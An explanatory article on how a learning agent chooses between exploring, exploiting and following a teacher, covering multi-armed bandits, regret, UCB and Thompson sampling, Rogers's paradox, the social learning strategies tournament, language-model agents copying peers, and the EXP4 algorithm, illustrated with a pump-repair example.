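# Exploring, exploiting or following a teacher: how a learning agent should choose

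## The three sources of action and how they are scored

A learning agent is a system that acts, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can do this from its own experience. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines imitation learning as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents. A policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action, or to probabilities of actions. Many agents can learn in both ways, such as a robot with an operator standing by, or a small language model that trains beside a larger one. The operator or the larger model is a teacher, which here means any outside source of recommended actions. The agent needs an arbitration rule to decide whether to try something new, repeat what has worked or follow the teacher. It often cannot know beforehand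 whether its teacher is proficient, as the definition of imitation learning requires.

Suppose an agent looks after a pump that keeps developing the same fault. Each time, the agent can reset the controller, clean the filter or replace the valve, and it sees only whether the repair it chose worked. A technician recommends a repair each time. The arithmetic below assumes that resetting works on 50% of faults, cleaning on 70% and replacing on 80%, and that the technician always recommends cleaning. The agent doesn't know these success rates. It can explore (replace the valve, which it has hardly tried), exploit (use the repair with the best record so far) or do what the technician recommends.

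*Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (2025) contains about the simplest arbitration rule one could write. If advice arrives, the agent takes it. If none arrives, the agent picks a random action with a small probability, which shrinks from 0.2 to 0.01, and otherwise picks the action it currently rates highest. Two separate numbers describe the teacher: how often it is available, and how often its advice is correct when it comes. All three sources are present in this rule, but nothing in it weighs them. Once the agent has selected a teacher, it obeys bad advice as readily as good. (A well-known computer tournament had the same three moves under the names Innovate, Observe and Exploit.)

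### Two dilemmas that overlap

Agrawal's *Dilemmas in Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* describes two problems. The familiar one is whether to try more actions in the hope of higher reward or stay with the best action found so far. The other is whether to copy a teacher, when there is one, or learn from reward. Copying makes exploration simpler, but a mediocre teacher limits how well the agent can perform. An agent that always obeys the technician will keep fixing 70% of faults and never learn about the valve.

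The dilemmas overlap because following a teacher can be a way of either exploiting or exploring. If the agent has good reason to think that cleaning is the best repair, obeying the technician is exploitation. If it has never cleaned the filter, obeying is an experiment that also tests the technician's reliability, and the result will inform the agent's later choices even if the technician leaves. *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the learner as choosing between exploiting a source it trusts, testing a dubious one to see how reliable it is, and relying on its own experience.

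In *Rebellious Student*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems with a teacher that was the same model shown a correct solution. Words to which the teacher gave a higher probability than the student did tended to close off the reasoning ("conclude", "final"), and they call this direction exploit. Words that the student chose against the teacher's prediction tended to open a new path ("wait", "another"), and they call this direction explore. Giving extra weight to explore words in attempts that reached the right answer brought one 8-billion-parameter model to an average of 27.9% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition exam, compared with 19.8% for ordinary reward training and 17.3% for a method that favoured the teacher's words.

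A teacher that knows much less than the student can still help it explore. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*, had a 7-billion-parameter model finish solutions that a far smaller model had begun. Although most of the openings gave no real guidance or were wrong, the larger model solved 70.71% of problems at least once in 128 tries, against 67.76% after reward training alone. More accurate openings from models of the student's own family helped less, apparently because they led it nowhere unfamiliar. The model had scored 72.15% on this measure before any reward training, so the weak helper preserved some variety that training would otherwise have destroyed, but did not add to what the model could do at the start.

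There are also tasks where the agent's own exploration finds no reward. In *PIVOT*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used logic puzzles that the student almost never solved. When every attempt in a group fails, every reward is zero and the student has nothing to learn from. A stretch of the teacher's reasoning may then be the student's only way to a reward. But on one puzzle, correct opening steps barely helped the student until the training also pushed it to reproduce those steps itself.

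### The bandit and its regret

The pump is an example of a multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") and sees only the reward of the arm it chose. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, but *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) traces the original motivation to medical trials, where each patient receives one treatment and the doctor never sees how another would have worked. In the basic version, each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution that the agent does not know.

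The usual score is regret, the reward lost by comparison with a stated benchmark. In the textbook case the benchmark is always playing the best arm. If M is the average reward of the best arm and m(t) that of the arm chosen in round t, regret after T rounds is

R(T) = M × T − [m(1) + m(2) + … + m(T)].

Each time the agent cleans the filter, it adds 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 to its regret, whether or not that repair succeeds. Over 200 faults, an agent that always obeys the technician has a regret of 20. Another agent tries each repair ten times and then always replaces the valve. Its regret is 10 × 0.3 + 10 × 0.1 = 4, and it stops growing after the trials. So obeying the technician gives less regret if there are fewer than 40 faults, and more regret if there are more than 40. This comparison makes the second agent look better than it is, because ten trials of each repair are not much evidence. About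 one time in five, cleaning will succeed more often than replacing by luck.

Three standard methods spread exploration more sensibly. Suppose the agent has replaced the valve 4 times, with 2 successes, and cleaned the filter 40 times, with 28 successes. This example leaves out resetting.

Epsilon-greedy picks a random arm with a small probability, epsilon, and otherwise picks the arm with the best average. With epsilon at 0.1 and three arms, it would replace the valve about one time in thirty. Its weakness is that the random picks don't depend on past results, so they keep testing a hopeless arm as often as a promising one.

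The upper confidence bound method adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average, and the agent picks the arm with the highest total. In UCB1 the bonus is √(2 ln T / n), where T is the number of faults and n is the number of times the agent has tried the arm. For T = 200 the valve scores 0.50 + 1.63 = 2.13 and the filter scores 0.70 + 0.51 = 1.21, so the agent replaces the valve. An arm can score highest because it has done well or because the agent knows little about it. Slivkins proves that regret under this rule grows roughly with the square root of T, while regret under epsilon-greedy grows roughly with T to the power 2/3. If the number of faults quadruples, the first bound about doubles and the second grows to about two and a half times its size.

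Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's success rate, draws one value from each distribution and picks the arm with the highest value. If every outcome is a success or a failure and the prior is uniform, each distribution is a Beta with parameters 1 + successes and 1 + failures. Here the method would pick the valve slightly less than one time in five. As evidence accumulates, the distributions narrow and exploration fades without a preset schedule.

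This last method can also use a teacher's information. A known bound on the regret of Thompson sampling is proportional to √(T × H), where H is the agent's initial uncertainty (its entropy) about which arm is best. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that data from an expert who already plays the best arm reduce H in this bound by the amount of information the data contain about which arm is best. If the data narrow three equally likely candidates to two, the bound falls by about a fifth. This result assumes that the expert does play the best arm, and they treat unreliable experts separately.

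### When actions have consequences

In most tasks, unlike in a bandit, today's choice affects tomorrow's problem. A careless repair, for example, may leave the pump in worse shape for the next fault. The standard model for such tasks is the Markov decision process. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) defines it as five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another after each action, the reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that determines how much later rewards count. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy.

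Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives an example with two states, A and B, and two actions, move and stay. Moving from A reaches B with probability 0.8. Staying in A keeps the agent there with probability 0.9 and takes it to B with probability 0.1. Staying in B always succeeds and earns a reward of 1, and no other action earns a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, B is worth 10 to an agent that stays there. A is worth about 8.8 under the policy "move, then stay" and 4.7 under "always stay".

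A teacher who always recommends staying gives perfect advice in B, but following it in A loses the agent almost half the reward it could have had. The immediate reward in A is zero for either action, so an agent that judged advice by the next reward would not notice the problem. In such tasks, a teacher's reliability varies with the state, and the evidence about it can arrive late. Regret still applies, but *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it as the difference in expected return between the optimal policy and the agent's own.

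### How teachers differ

The technician names one repair before the agent acts, which Najar and Chetouani call an instruction. A teacher can also narrow the options without choosing among them, give a demonstration by performing the task, or wait until the agent has acted and then either grade the action (evaluative feedback) or name the right one (corrective feedback). These signals carry quite different amounts of information. "Resetting was a mistake" leaves two repairs open, while "you should have replaced the valve" leaves one. The expert in the work of Jarne Ornia and colleagues shows only outcomes, so the learner sees that the pump runs and has to work out which repair could have achieved it.

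Extra information from the teacher can make a student worse. In *Residual Advantage* (2026), the teacher scores only the words that the student, a language model, produces. When the researchers also pushed the student towards the teacher's own first choice, students that only imitated improved slightly, but those that also learned from correctness rewards got worse. The researchers conjecture that the stronger guidance reduces exploration.

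Some teachers give advice unprompted and others wait for a request. *Learning to Trust* (2025) makes asking one of the agent's actions. Each request, or consultation, may take time, money or part of a fixed allowance. The student holds that allowance in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020), while the teacher holds it in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), which treats the teacher as a learner with its own exploration problem. For the teacher, advising counts as exploitation and keeping quiet counts as exploration.

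What the teacher can see matters at least as much as how skilled it is. In *Teaching a Robot Dog New Tricks* (2026), the teachers learn from foot contact forces that the student never senses. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that a teacher whose decisions rest on such hidden information leaves an irreducible gap between its performance and the student's. Suppose the pump has two equally common kinds of fault. Replacing the valve fixes every fault of the first kind and 60% of the second; cleaning fixes 60% of the first and 80% of the second. The overall rates are still 80% and 70%. A second technician can tell the kinds apart by ear and always recommends the better repair, so the technician and any agent that obeys will fix 90%. But an agent that cannot hear the difference, and learns only to reproduce the technician's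 habits, will choose between the two repairs at random, making each half the time. It fixes 75%, less than the 80% it would fix by ignoring the technician and always replacing the valve. The loss from copying a teacher that acts on information the student lacks is called the imitation gap. Agrawal notes that one way to avoid this loss is for the student to get the missing information through actions the teacher would never need, such as opening the casing to look.

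Teachers also differ in whether they change over time. The robot dog's teachers are frozen before the student starts. The adviser in *AdviSD* (2026) is still learning, so each update changes its advice and the failures it meets next. In *Learning to Trust*, the adviser's quality shifts partway through, and an agent that assumes a constant adviser is slow to notice. A long record of good advice is therefore strong evidence about a frozen teacher but much weaker evidence about the other two.

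### Which benchmark?

Regret is measured against a benchmark, and the choice of benchmark can make a good rule look bad. In the earlier example of the technician who always recommends cleaning, an agent's arbitration rule might be on course to fix 146 out of 200 faults.

| Benchmark | Expected repairs in 200 faults | Regret of the agent that fixes 146 |
|---|---|---|
| Best action: always replace the valve | 160 | 14 |
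| Best source: the agent's own learner, working alone | 156 | 10 |
| The teacher: always obey the technician | 140 | −6 |

In this example, the own learner is the agent that tries each repair ten times and then settles on the valve. The arbitration rule is a success when measured against the teacher, but it does harm when measured against the best source, because the agent would have fixed ten more faults without the technician.

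The order of the rows is not fixed either. The technician with the good ear fixes 180 faults in 200, while the best single repair, replacing the valve, fixes 160. An agent that always replaced the valve would have zero regret by the textbook measure, yet it would fix 20 fewer faults than an agent that obeyed the technician. The best action is a demanding benchmark only when one action suits every case. Otherwise the fair comparison is with the best policy, and one has to specify whether to count only policies that use what the agent can observe or also those that use what the teacher can hear.

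A poor teacher is easy to beat, and for longer tasks the optimal policy may be an unrealistic standard. *Learning to Search Better Than Your Teacher* (2015) combines regret to the teacher with regret to the agent's own one-step deviations, meaning what the agent would have gained by changing a single action and then carrying on as before. An agent that does well on the combined measure either keeps up with its teacher and can gain little from any single change, or has already improved on the teacher by a wide margin. The two are combined partly because, with an arbitrarily bad teacher, a guarantee on the one-step deviations alone can take exponentially long to achieve.

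## When learning from others pays

Before an agent can weigh a teacher's advice against its own experience, its designer has to decide whether it should learn from others at all. Copying spares the agent trial and error, but what it copies may be out of date, and if every agent copies, none of them discovers anything. Anthropologists and biologists have studied this trade-off for decades in their work on social learning, which means learning by watching or interacting with others. The teachers in their models are mostly other learners who face the same problem and aren't trying to teach anyone.

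### Rogers's paradox

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, invented a species called the snerdwump, whose world is always in one of two states. Each state has one right behaviour. A snerdwump has fitness w + b if it behaves rightly and w − b if it doesn't. In each generation something disturbs the world with probability u, and afterwards either state is equally likely. An individual learner always finds the right behaviour, but the effort uses up a share c of the benefit, so its fitness is

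w + b(1 − c).

A copier adopts the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation. That member may have copied too, and so on back to somebody who actually examined the world. Once a disturbance has intervened, the information is worth nothing on average. If copying is free and a share p of the population copies, adding up the possible ages of the information gives a copier a fitness of

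w + b(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u)).

The table uses the values that Rogers chose for his graph: w = b = 1, c = 0.9 and u = 0.8.

| Share of snerdwumps that copy | Individual learner's fitness | Copier's fitness | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| 3 in 10 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 5 in 9 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Almost all | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Copying spreads as long as copiers do better than individual learners, so the population settles where 5 in 9 copy. The two kinds then do equally well, and since individual learners always have a fitness of 1.10, so does everyone. Average fitness is therefore the same as if copying had never appeared, a result known as Rogers's paradox. Only three quarters of the snerdwumps now behave correctly, whereas all of them would in a population of individual learners, but the effort that copiers save exactly offsets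 their mistakes.

In the second row of the table, 3 in 10 agents copy, and the average is slightly higher than without copying. Natural selection can't hold the population at that mix, because any individual learner would gain by switching to copying, but a designer who sets the rule for every agent could.

The result doesn't depend much on the details of the snerdwump model. *The Evolution of Social Learning Strategies* (2009) describes copiers as information scroungers, who easily get information that others worked to produce. *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* reproduces the paradox in a bandit whose rewards change over time, where the copiers' payoff falls towards zero as their share grows. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* adds age groups to the model, and pure copying still fails to raise average fitness. Besides leaving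 copiers with stale information, imitation amplifies random errors, as when one jumpy wildebeest sets off a stampede, according to *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence*.

Rogers acknowledged that his copiers don't prefer successful individuals or better behaviours, never improve what they copy, and don't consider the quality of the available information when deciding whether to copy. According to the age-group study's summary of later theory, copying raises average fitness only if it makes individual learning easier or more accurate. One strategy that does this is critical social learning, in which an agent copies first, checks the result, and learns alone if the copied behaviour doesn't work.

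### Copying an AI system that copies everyone

In *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) add an AI system to this kind of model. They simulate 1,000 people in a world that changes with probability 0.01 at each step. A change makes everyone's behaviour wrong until they learn again. People whose behaviour is right survive each step with probability 0.93, and the others survive with probability 0.85. A person who learns alone succeeds 62.7% of the time, after a penalty for learning that way. The AI system copies the whole population at the end of every step, so its chance of being right equals the share of people who were right. Anyone can learn from it without a penalty.

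In the long run, 58% of people behaved correctly, the same share as when everyone had to learn alone. Making other people harder to copy, and the AI system easier by comparison, didn't change this share.

Collins and colleagues then tried two safeguards. The first made the AI system unavailable whenever it was less likely to be right than a person learning alone. People relied on it much less, but the share who behaved correctly stayed the same. The second, critical social learning, raised that share because people checked the system's answer and learned alone if it was wrong. If the system is right 58% of the time and learning alone fails 37.3% of the time, a person who does this succeeds with probability 1 − 0.42 × 0.373, or about 84%. (The system's own accuracy would also rise, because it would be copying a better-informed population.) This assumes that people can tell whether an answer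 worked, which is reasonable for a pump repair but much less so for advice about a pension. The benefit was also smaller when the world changed very fast.

What the AI system learns from matters too. When it could investigate the world itself, using few resources and with a high success rate, the population did substantially better. When it investigated often and badly, the population did worse unless people checked its answers. In another version, each use of the AI system cut a person's success rate at learning alone by a tenth, so ten uses would take it from 62.7% to about 22%. When people could copy only the AI system, the population ended up knowing less than it did with critical social learning and no such penalty. When people could also copy one another, they gradually moved away from the AI system and most of the harm disappeared.

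None of this work involved real people or AI systems, and the basic result is about a system that only mirrors what people already know. A system that learns by running code or playing against itself is closer to the version that investigates for itself.

### A tournament of learning strategies

Snerdwumps are born either copiers or individual learners, but an agent that can choose afresh each time has too many possible strategies for anyone to analyse one by one. Rendell and colleagues therefore offered €10,000 for the best strategy and received 104 entries, as they report in *Why Copy Others?* (2010). Most entries came from academics, but a strategy by two school students finished tenth.

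The game was a bandit with 100 arms. The organisers drew each arm's payoff from an exponential distribution, in which most payoffs are small and a few are large. In every round each payoff had a fixed probability of changing to a new draw. An agent could make one of three moves per round:

- Innovate showed it the exact payoff of a random arm that it didn't yet know.
- Observe showed it an arm that some other agent was using, with an error in the payoff and occasionally the wrong arm altogether.
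- Exploit used an arm it already knew, and only this move earned anything.

Agents therefore earned nothing in a round spent on either kind of learning. Each agent had a 1 in 50 chance of dying in each round and being replaced. Agents with higher average earnings were more likely to be the parents of the replacements, which usually inherited the parent's strategy. A strategy's score was the share of the population that used it in the last quarter of a 10,000-round simulation. All 104 strategies first competed in pairs, and the ten best then competed together under a range of conditions.

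Scores in the first stage ranged from 0.02 to 0.89, and a regression on five features of the strategies accounted for about three quarters of this variation. Two features had by far the largest standardised effects. Strategies scored higher when more of their learning consisted of Observe (0.42), and lower when the time at which they first began to exploit varied more (−0.42), because they sometimes waited too long. Spending a large share of rounds on learning of either kind lowered scores (−0.17), and long runs of exploiting between rounds of learning raised them (0.16). Good strategies also learned at the right time, within about three rounds of a fall in payoffs.

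The strategy discountmachine, by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap, won both stages and learned almost entirely by observing. Fogarty, Rendell and Laland (2012), in *Mental time travel, memory and the social learning strategies tournament*, report that it could innovate only when it belonged to the first generation of a new simulation and there was nobody established to watch. To check that copying explained its success, the organisers rewrote it to learn only by Innovate and reran part of the final, where it came last. In a direct contest between the two versions, the innovating version could not establish itself until the probability of payoffs changing reached 50% per round.

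### Why copying won

The organisers hadn't expected this, and Observe seemed like a poor move. In the first stage, 53% of Observe moves taught the agent nothing new, mostly because it already knew the arm it saw. Observe also gave noisy information, while Innovate was always accurate.

Observe had one large advantage. Agents generally exploit the best arm they know, so a copier sees an arm that somebody has already picked out from several. Suppose that payoffs are exponential with an average of 1. A random trial then yields 1 on average. The lowest of five such payoffs averages 1/5, the gap to the next averages 1/4, then 1/3, 1/2 and 1, so the best of the five averages

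1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 2.28.

Copying someone who uses the best of five options they know yields, on average, more than twice the reward of trying an option at random. If they know only two options, copying the better one still yields an average of 1.5 times the reward of a random trial.

An agent that already has a decent option needs to consider its chance of finding a better one. If its best arm yields 2, a random trial beats that about 14% of the time, and the best of five arms another agent knows beats it about 52% of the time. Even if the agent learned nothing from 53% of its observations, copying would still lead to an improvement nearly twice as often as a random trial. When Rendell and colleagues changed the simulation so that copiers could no longer benefit from other agents' selection of their best arms, strategies that relied on copying did badly. They conclude that a copier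 may not need to be choosy about when to copy, provided that the agents it copies have picked the best of at least two options.

Filtering explains why an observed arm tends to be good when the copier first sees it. Discountmachine also had a way of deciding how long to go on believing it. If the agent saw payoff w some i rounds ago, the average payoff of all arms is m, and payoffs change with probability p per round, the strategy valued the arm at

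w(1 − p)^i + m(1 − (1 − p)^i).

The factor (1 − p)^i is the probability that the payoff hasn't changed in the i rounds since the agent observed it. Suppose the agent observed a payoff of 5 twenty rounds ago, the average payoff is 1, and the probability of a change in each round is 0.05. The payoff is unchanged with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36, so the arm's expected payoff is now 5 × 0.36 + 1 × 0.64, or about 2.4. After 14 rounds, the agent should prefer an arm whose payoff it has just observed to be 3.

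The agent didn't know p. Fogarty and colleagues explain that it counted how often the payoffs of its known arms had changed and divided by the number of rounds for which it had known them. The runner-up used the same valuation formula. A rival called SpyNWork ignored anything older than 25 rounds, which amounts to assuming p = 0.04 whatever the evidence, and it finished 34th in the first stage. Of the top 20 strategies in that stage, 10 either estimated the conditions and made predictions from them or discounted old information. Estimating p was no guarantee of success, though. In the regression, strategies that did so scored no better than others once the remaining features were taken into account. (Fixed windows and discounting come up again later, for teachers whose reliability changes.)

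### What copying does to the rest of the population

A strategy won the tournament by taking over the population, which did not necessarily raise the population's average payoff. Rendell and colleagues also ran each finalist in a population with no other strategies. The better a strategy had done in the tournament, the lower the average payoff of its population tended to be. When all the finalists played together, the average payoff was below what some of the lower-ranked strategies achieved alone. Discountmachine did well partly by copying its rivals' discoveries, and as it displaced them, there were fewer discoveries to copy.

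Copying errors were useful here. When an agent tried to copy one arm and got another by mistake, a new arm entered the population without anyone innovating. With these errors switched off, populations that learned only by copying could no longer keep their payoffs high. Discountmachine still won the mixed contest without copying errors, because other strategies were innovating.

The tournament therefore narrows Rogers's result rather than overturning it. Copying benefited the individual far more than the snerdwump model suggests, because copiers saw a filtered sample of behaviours, but they still depended on others to explore. A second tournament, described in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, also let agents improve behaviours they already knew. Improved behaviours had higher payoffs, but improving them was generally not worthwhile for the agent that did the work,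 and simple copiers did well once others had made many improvements.

According to *Social learning and memory*, one of the most consistent results in the field is that copying helps most in fairly stable environments, since fast change makes other people's information obsolete. Copying may also help more when good solutions are hard to find. In the experiment in *Social learning solves the problem of narrow-peaked search landscapes*, people designed artefacts for a score, and those who worked alone did much worse when good designs were rare and near misses gave no hint of them. Simulations in *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* favoured copying most strongly among learners of intermediate capacity, and under some conditions copying did harm. People may copy too little. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* notes that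 several research groups have found people copying less in the laboratory than would maximise their earnings.

### Language models that can watch their peers

*From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) adapted the tournament for language models. Ten agents played a 25-armed bandit for 100 rounds, each for its own reward. In every round, an agent could look at one peer's previous arm and payoff, and then had to pull an arm. In the original tournament, looking used up the round. Here, deciding whether to look, choosing a peer and choosing an arm all drew on one allowance of 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces), and an agent that ran out before it pulled an arm earned nothing.

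Jha and colleagues first tested whether agents could gain by learning from their peers. Their hierarchical rule applies the upper confidence bound method twice. It first chooses a source, treating the agent itself and each of its peers as arms. If the source is a peer, the agent adds that peer's last arm and payoff to its own records. The rule then applies the method to those records to pick an arm. Over 100 rounds, agents with this rule earned 25.7 more than agents that used the upper confidence bound method alone, or about 0.26 per round, mainly because they found good arms sooner. The advantage held when payoffs changed every 25 rounds but weakened when they changed every 10, although in those tests the agents knew when a change had occurred. Agents using this rule gave up no tokens to look at a peer, so the gain shows that the information was useful but not how many tokens an agent should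 give up for it.

Three language models did not get this benefit. The table compares each model with access to peers against the same model working alone.

| Model | Change in total reward | Change in reward per token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +1.5% | −29.6% |
| Ministral-3-14B | +4.0% | −41.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −20.7% | −51.9% |

Only GPT-OSS's drop in reward per token is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The other two models earned about the same reward as before but used more tokens.

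When a GPT-OSS agent pulled a copied arm and had also discovered one itself, the copied arm was better 93% of the time, so bad choices of what to copy were not the cause. Part of the trouble was that the agents converged on the good arms they could see and stopped trying the others, which is Rogers's problem again. They also used tokens deliberating about whom to watch. Qwen agents managed to pull an arm in 98% of rounds when alone but only 81% when they could observe peers.

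Jha and colleagues tried a fix for each problem and also gave it to the solo agents for a fair comparison. Reserving half of the tokens for the pull raised the completion rate of Qwen's social agents by about 20 percentage points. Blocking observation in a random 15% of turns, and requiring an untried arm in those turns, made GPT-OSS agents explore more widely. Neither fix made social agents reliably better than solo agents. With Ministral, forced exploration raised the solo agents' reward by 1.03 per round but the social agents' by only 0.33. It also left more of the social agents without enough tokens to finish their turn.

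Copying an arm is a very simple kind of learning, so the next experiments used skill files, written instructions that a model reads before it attempts a task. In one experiment, agents chose among eight fixed procedures for scheduling jobs. Agents with access to peers did better than solo agents that were confined to their starting procedure, but most of this advantage disappeared when the solo agents could also adopt any of the eight.

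In the main experiment, the agents could write and revise the files themselves. Populations of five worked on a test of following instructions, using either GPT-OSS-120B or GLM-5.3-Flash. With access to peers, GLM found good instructions sooner and its accuracy averaged 1.3 percentage points higher over the run, but the solo agents had nearly caught up by the end. GPT-OSS used about a third fewer tokens for learning when it had peers, but became no more accurate. Part of that saving was automatic, because a copied file already has a score, while a new revision has to be tested on 100 examples. When Jha and colleagues compared populations that had used the same number of tokens, neither model did clearly better with peers.

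Agents revised the files they copied and passed them on, so they were building on each other's work, but the variety shrank. In the GPT-OSS populations with peers, all five final files descended from a single first revision on average, whereas solo populations ended with nearly five separate lines. Timing also mattered. GLM agents finished 2.4 points higher when they had to spread four observations over the whole run than when they had to make all four in the first ten rounds, probably because their peers had produced little worth copying that early.

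For the models that Jha and colleagues tested, the decision to copy a peer was better left to a simple rule outside the model. When a confidence-bound rule or random choice determined when to copy, populations used 76 to 78% fewer learning tokens than solo agents under an automated search program, and their final accuracy was within about one point of the solo agents'. Choosing peers by their record showed no clear advantage over choosing them at random, possibly because copying had made the peers very similar. The models were all fairly small, and each population contained copies of a single model, so stronger or more varied agents could well behave differently.

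### From peers to a dedicated teacher

Rogers's paradox arises among peers because each new copier leaves one fewer individual learner to copy from. A dedicated teacher who learned the task elsewhere keeps that knowledge however much a student copies. The problem returns if the teacher's knowledge comes from its students, as with the AI system that Collins and colleagues simulated, or if the world changes and the teacher stops learning.

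The filtering effect, on the other hand, may be weaker with a teacher. Peers in the tournament received the payoffs of the arms they displayed, so they had a reason to display good ones. A technician who recommends repairs may never have compared them. If three repairs work on 50%, 70% and 80% of faults, a technician who adopted one at random and stuck to it out of habit would have an expected success rate of 67%. One who tried two at random and kept the better would average 77%, if the trials were long enough to tell them apart. The two technicians would give equally firm advice, so it helps to know how a teacher came to its recommendation, and in particular whether it saw the results of the alternatives.

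Peers in the tournament also faced the same payoffs as the copier, but a teacher with different goals or equipment may not. Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning*. Their agent sees its peers' actions but not their rewards, and some peers may act at random or have different goals. For each peer, the agent estimates how often the peer chooses each action, giving more weight to recent choices. It blends these frequencies with its own Thompson sampling probabilities by raising the frequencies to a power, multiplying the two and rescaling the result to sum to 1. It then scores each blend, favouring those that are decisive and close to both the peer's behaviour and its own beliefs. The agent acts on the best-scoring blend, or on its own probabilities if those score better.

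Suppose an agent assigns probabilities of 50% to cleaning the filter, 30% to replacing the valve and 20% to resetting the controller, while a peer replaces the valve 80% of the time and makes each of the other repairs 10% of the time. With a power of 2, the blend gives the valve 96%. The agent follows the peer because the blend has a lower, and therefore better, score than the agent's own probabilities (0.81 against 0.92). If the agent were instead 90% confident in cleaning and gave the valve only 1%, the blend would score 2.06 and its own probabilities 0.16, so it would ignore the peer.

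In simulations with ten arms, this method had lower regret than Thompson sampling alone, even when the only peer was a learner no better than the agent itself. The agent fell back on its own learning when the only peer was random or hostile, and it could pick out one useful peer among three hostile and two random ones. Two earlier methods, which assume that peers are on average worth following, did badly with that mix of peers. One of them did better than the new method at its standard settings when the peer was perfect. The new method is weakest at the start, when the agent has little experience for judging its peers. In one test, the agent often followed a peer that always chose the second-best arm, and stopped only when its own results had made the best arm clear.

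Agents in the 2010 tournament couldn't tell their peers apart, so they couldn't keep a record of who was worth copying. An agent with a single named teacher can start such a record with the first piece of advice, and it sees the reward each time it follows the teacher's advice.

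## Choosing among sources by the rewards they earn

The agent can't keep this record by simply counting how often each source was right, because it sees only the result of the repair it chose. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) gives a solution called EXP4, for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation using expert advice". An expert here is anything that recommends actions, so all three of the agent's sources qualify. The teacher and the agent's own current policy each recommend one repair, and an "explorer" recommends every repair with equal probability.

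### One round of EXP4

Each source has a weight, and all the weights start equal. For every fault, the agent takes five steps:

1. It mixes the recommendations, counting each source in proportion to its share of the total weight. This gives a probability for each repair.
2. It draws a repair from these probabilities and sees whether it works.
3. It divides the reward by the probability of the repair it drew. The result is that repair's estimated reward, and the other repairs get an estimate of zero.
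4. It credits each source with the estimated reward, multiplied by the probability that the source gave to that repair.
5. It multiplies each source's weight by e raised to the power (learning rate × credit).

Suppose the agent's own policy recommends replacing the valve and the technician recommends cleaning the filter. With equal weights, the probability of replacing the valve is 1/3 × 1/3 from the explorer plus 1/3 × 1 from the policy, or 4/9. Cleaning also has probability 4/9, and resetting has 1/9. The agent draws cleaning, which works and earns a reward of 1. Dividing that reward by the probability of cleaning gives an estimated reward of 1 ÷ (4/9) = 2.25. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights change as follows.

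| Source | Probability it gave to cleaning | Credit | Weight multiplied by | New share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer | 1/3 | 0.75 | 1.078 | 0.324 |
| Own policy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.300 |
| Teacher | 1 | 2.25 | 1.252 | 0.376 |

If the recommendations are the same for the next fault, the agent will clean with probability 0.48 and replace the valve with probability 0.41. If cleaning had failed, every credit would have been zero and no weight would have changed. In this version, a source with poor advice falls behind only because the others collect more credit. Slivkins describes a version that counts losses instead of rewards, in which the sources that recommended a failed repair lose weight directly.

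In the original algorithm, with a small probability γ, the agent ignores its sources and picks an action at random, so that no action's probability gets too close to zero. The worked round leaves this step out, and Slivkins proves that the version with costs doesn't need it.

The agent draws a repair at random, rather than following the source with the largest weight, because a rule without randomness is predictable. Slivkins shows that for any such rule there is a sequence of outcomes on which it fails in every round, even though the best of K options fails in at most one round in K. A pump is unlikely to produce such a sequence, but an opponent who studies the agent can.

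### Why the agent divides by the probability

The third step is importance weighting, which means dividing an observed reward by the probability of having observed it. Without it, the record would be biased towards whichever source the agent already followed. If the agent replaces the valve 80% of the time and cleans 10% of the time, the raw totals would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 successes per fault for the valve and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for cleaning. Cleaning would look nine times worse, although it is nearly as good. After the division, the averages are 0.8 and 0.7, which are the true success rates.

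These estimates are noisy. An action that the agent rarely draws has an estimate of zero most of the time and a very large one now and then. Suppose the three sources keep making the same recommendations for 200 faults. The policy's expected credit is 160, the teacher's is 140 and the explorer's is 133, so the policy should lead. But if the probabilities stayed at 4/9, the gap of 20 between the policy and the teacher would have a standard deviation of about 26, so the teacher could easily be ahead after 200 faults. That standard deviation is three times what it would be if the agent could see the results of both repairs every time.

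### How much the agent can lose

Auer and colleagues proved a limit on the expected regret of EXP4 against the best single source:

regret ≤ 1.72 × γ × G + K × ln N / γ.

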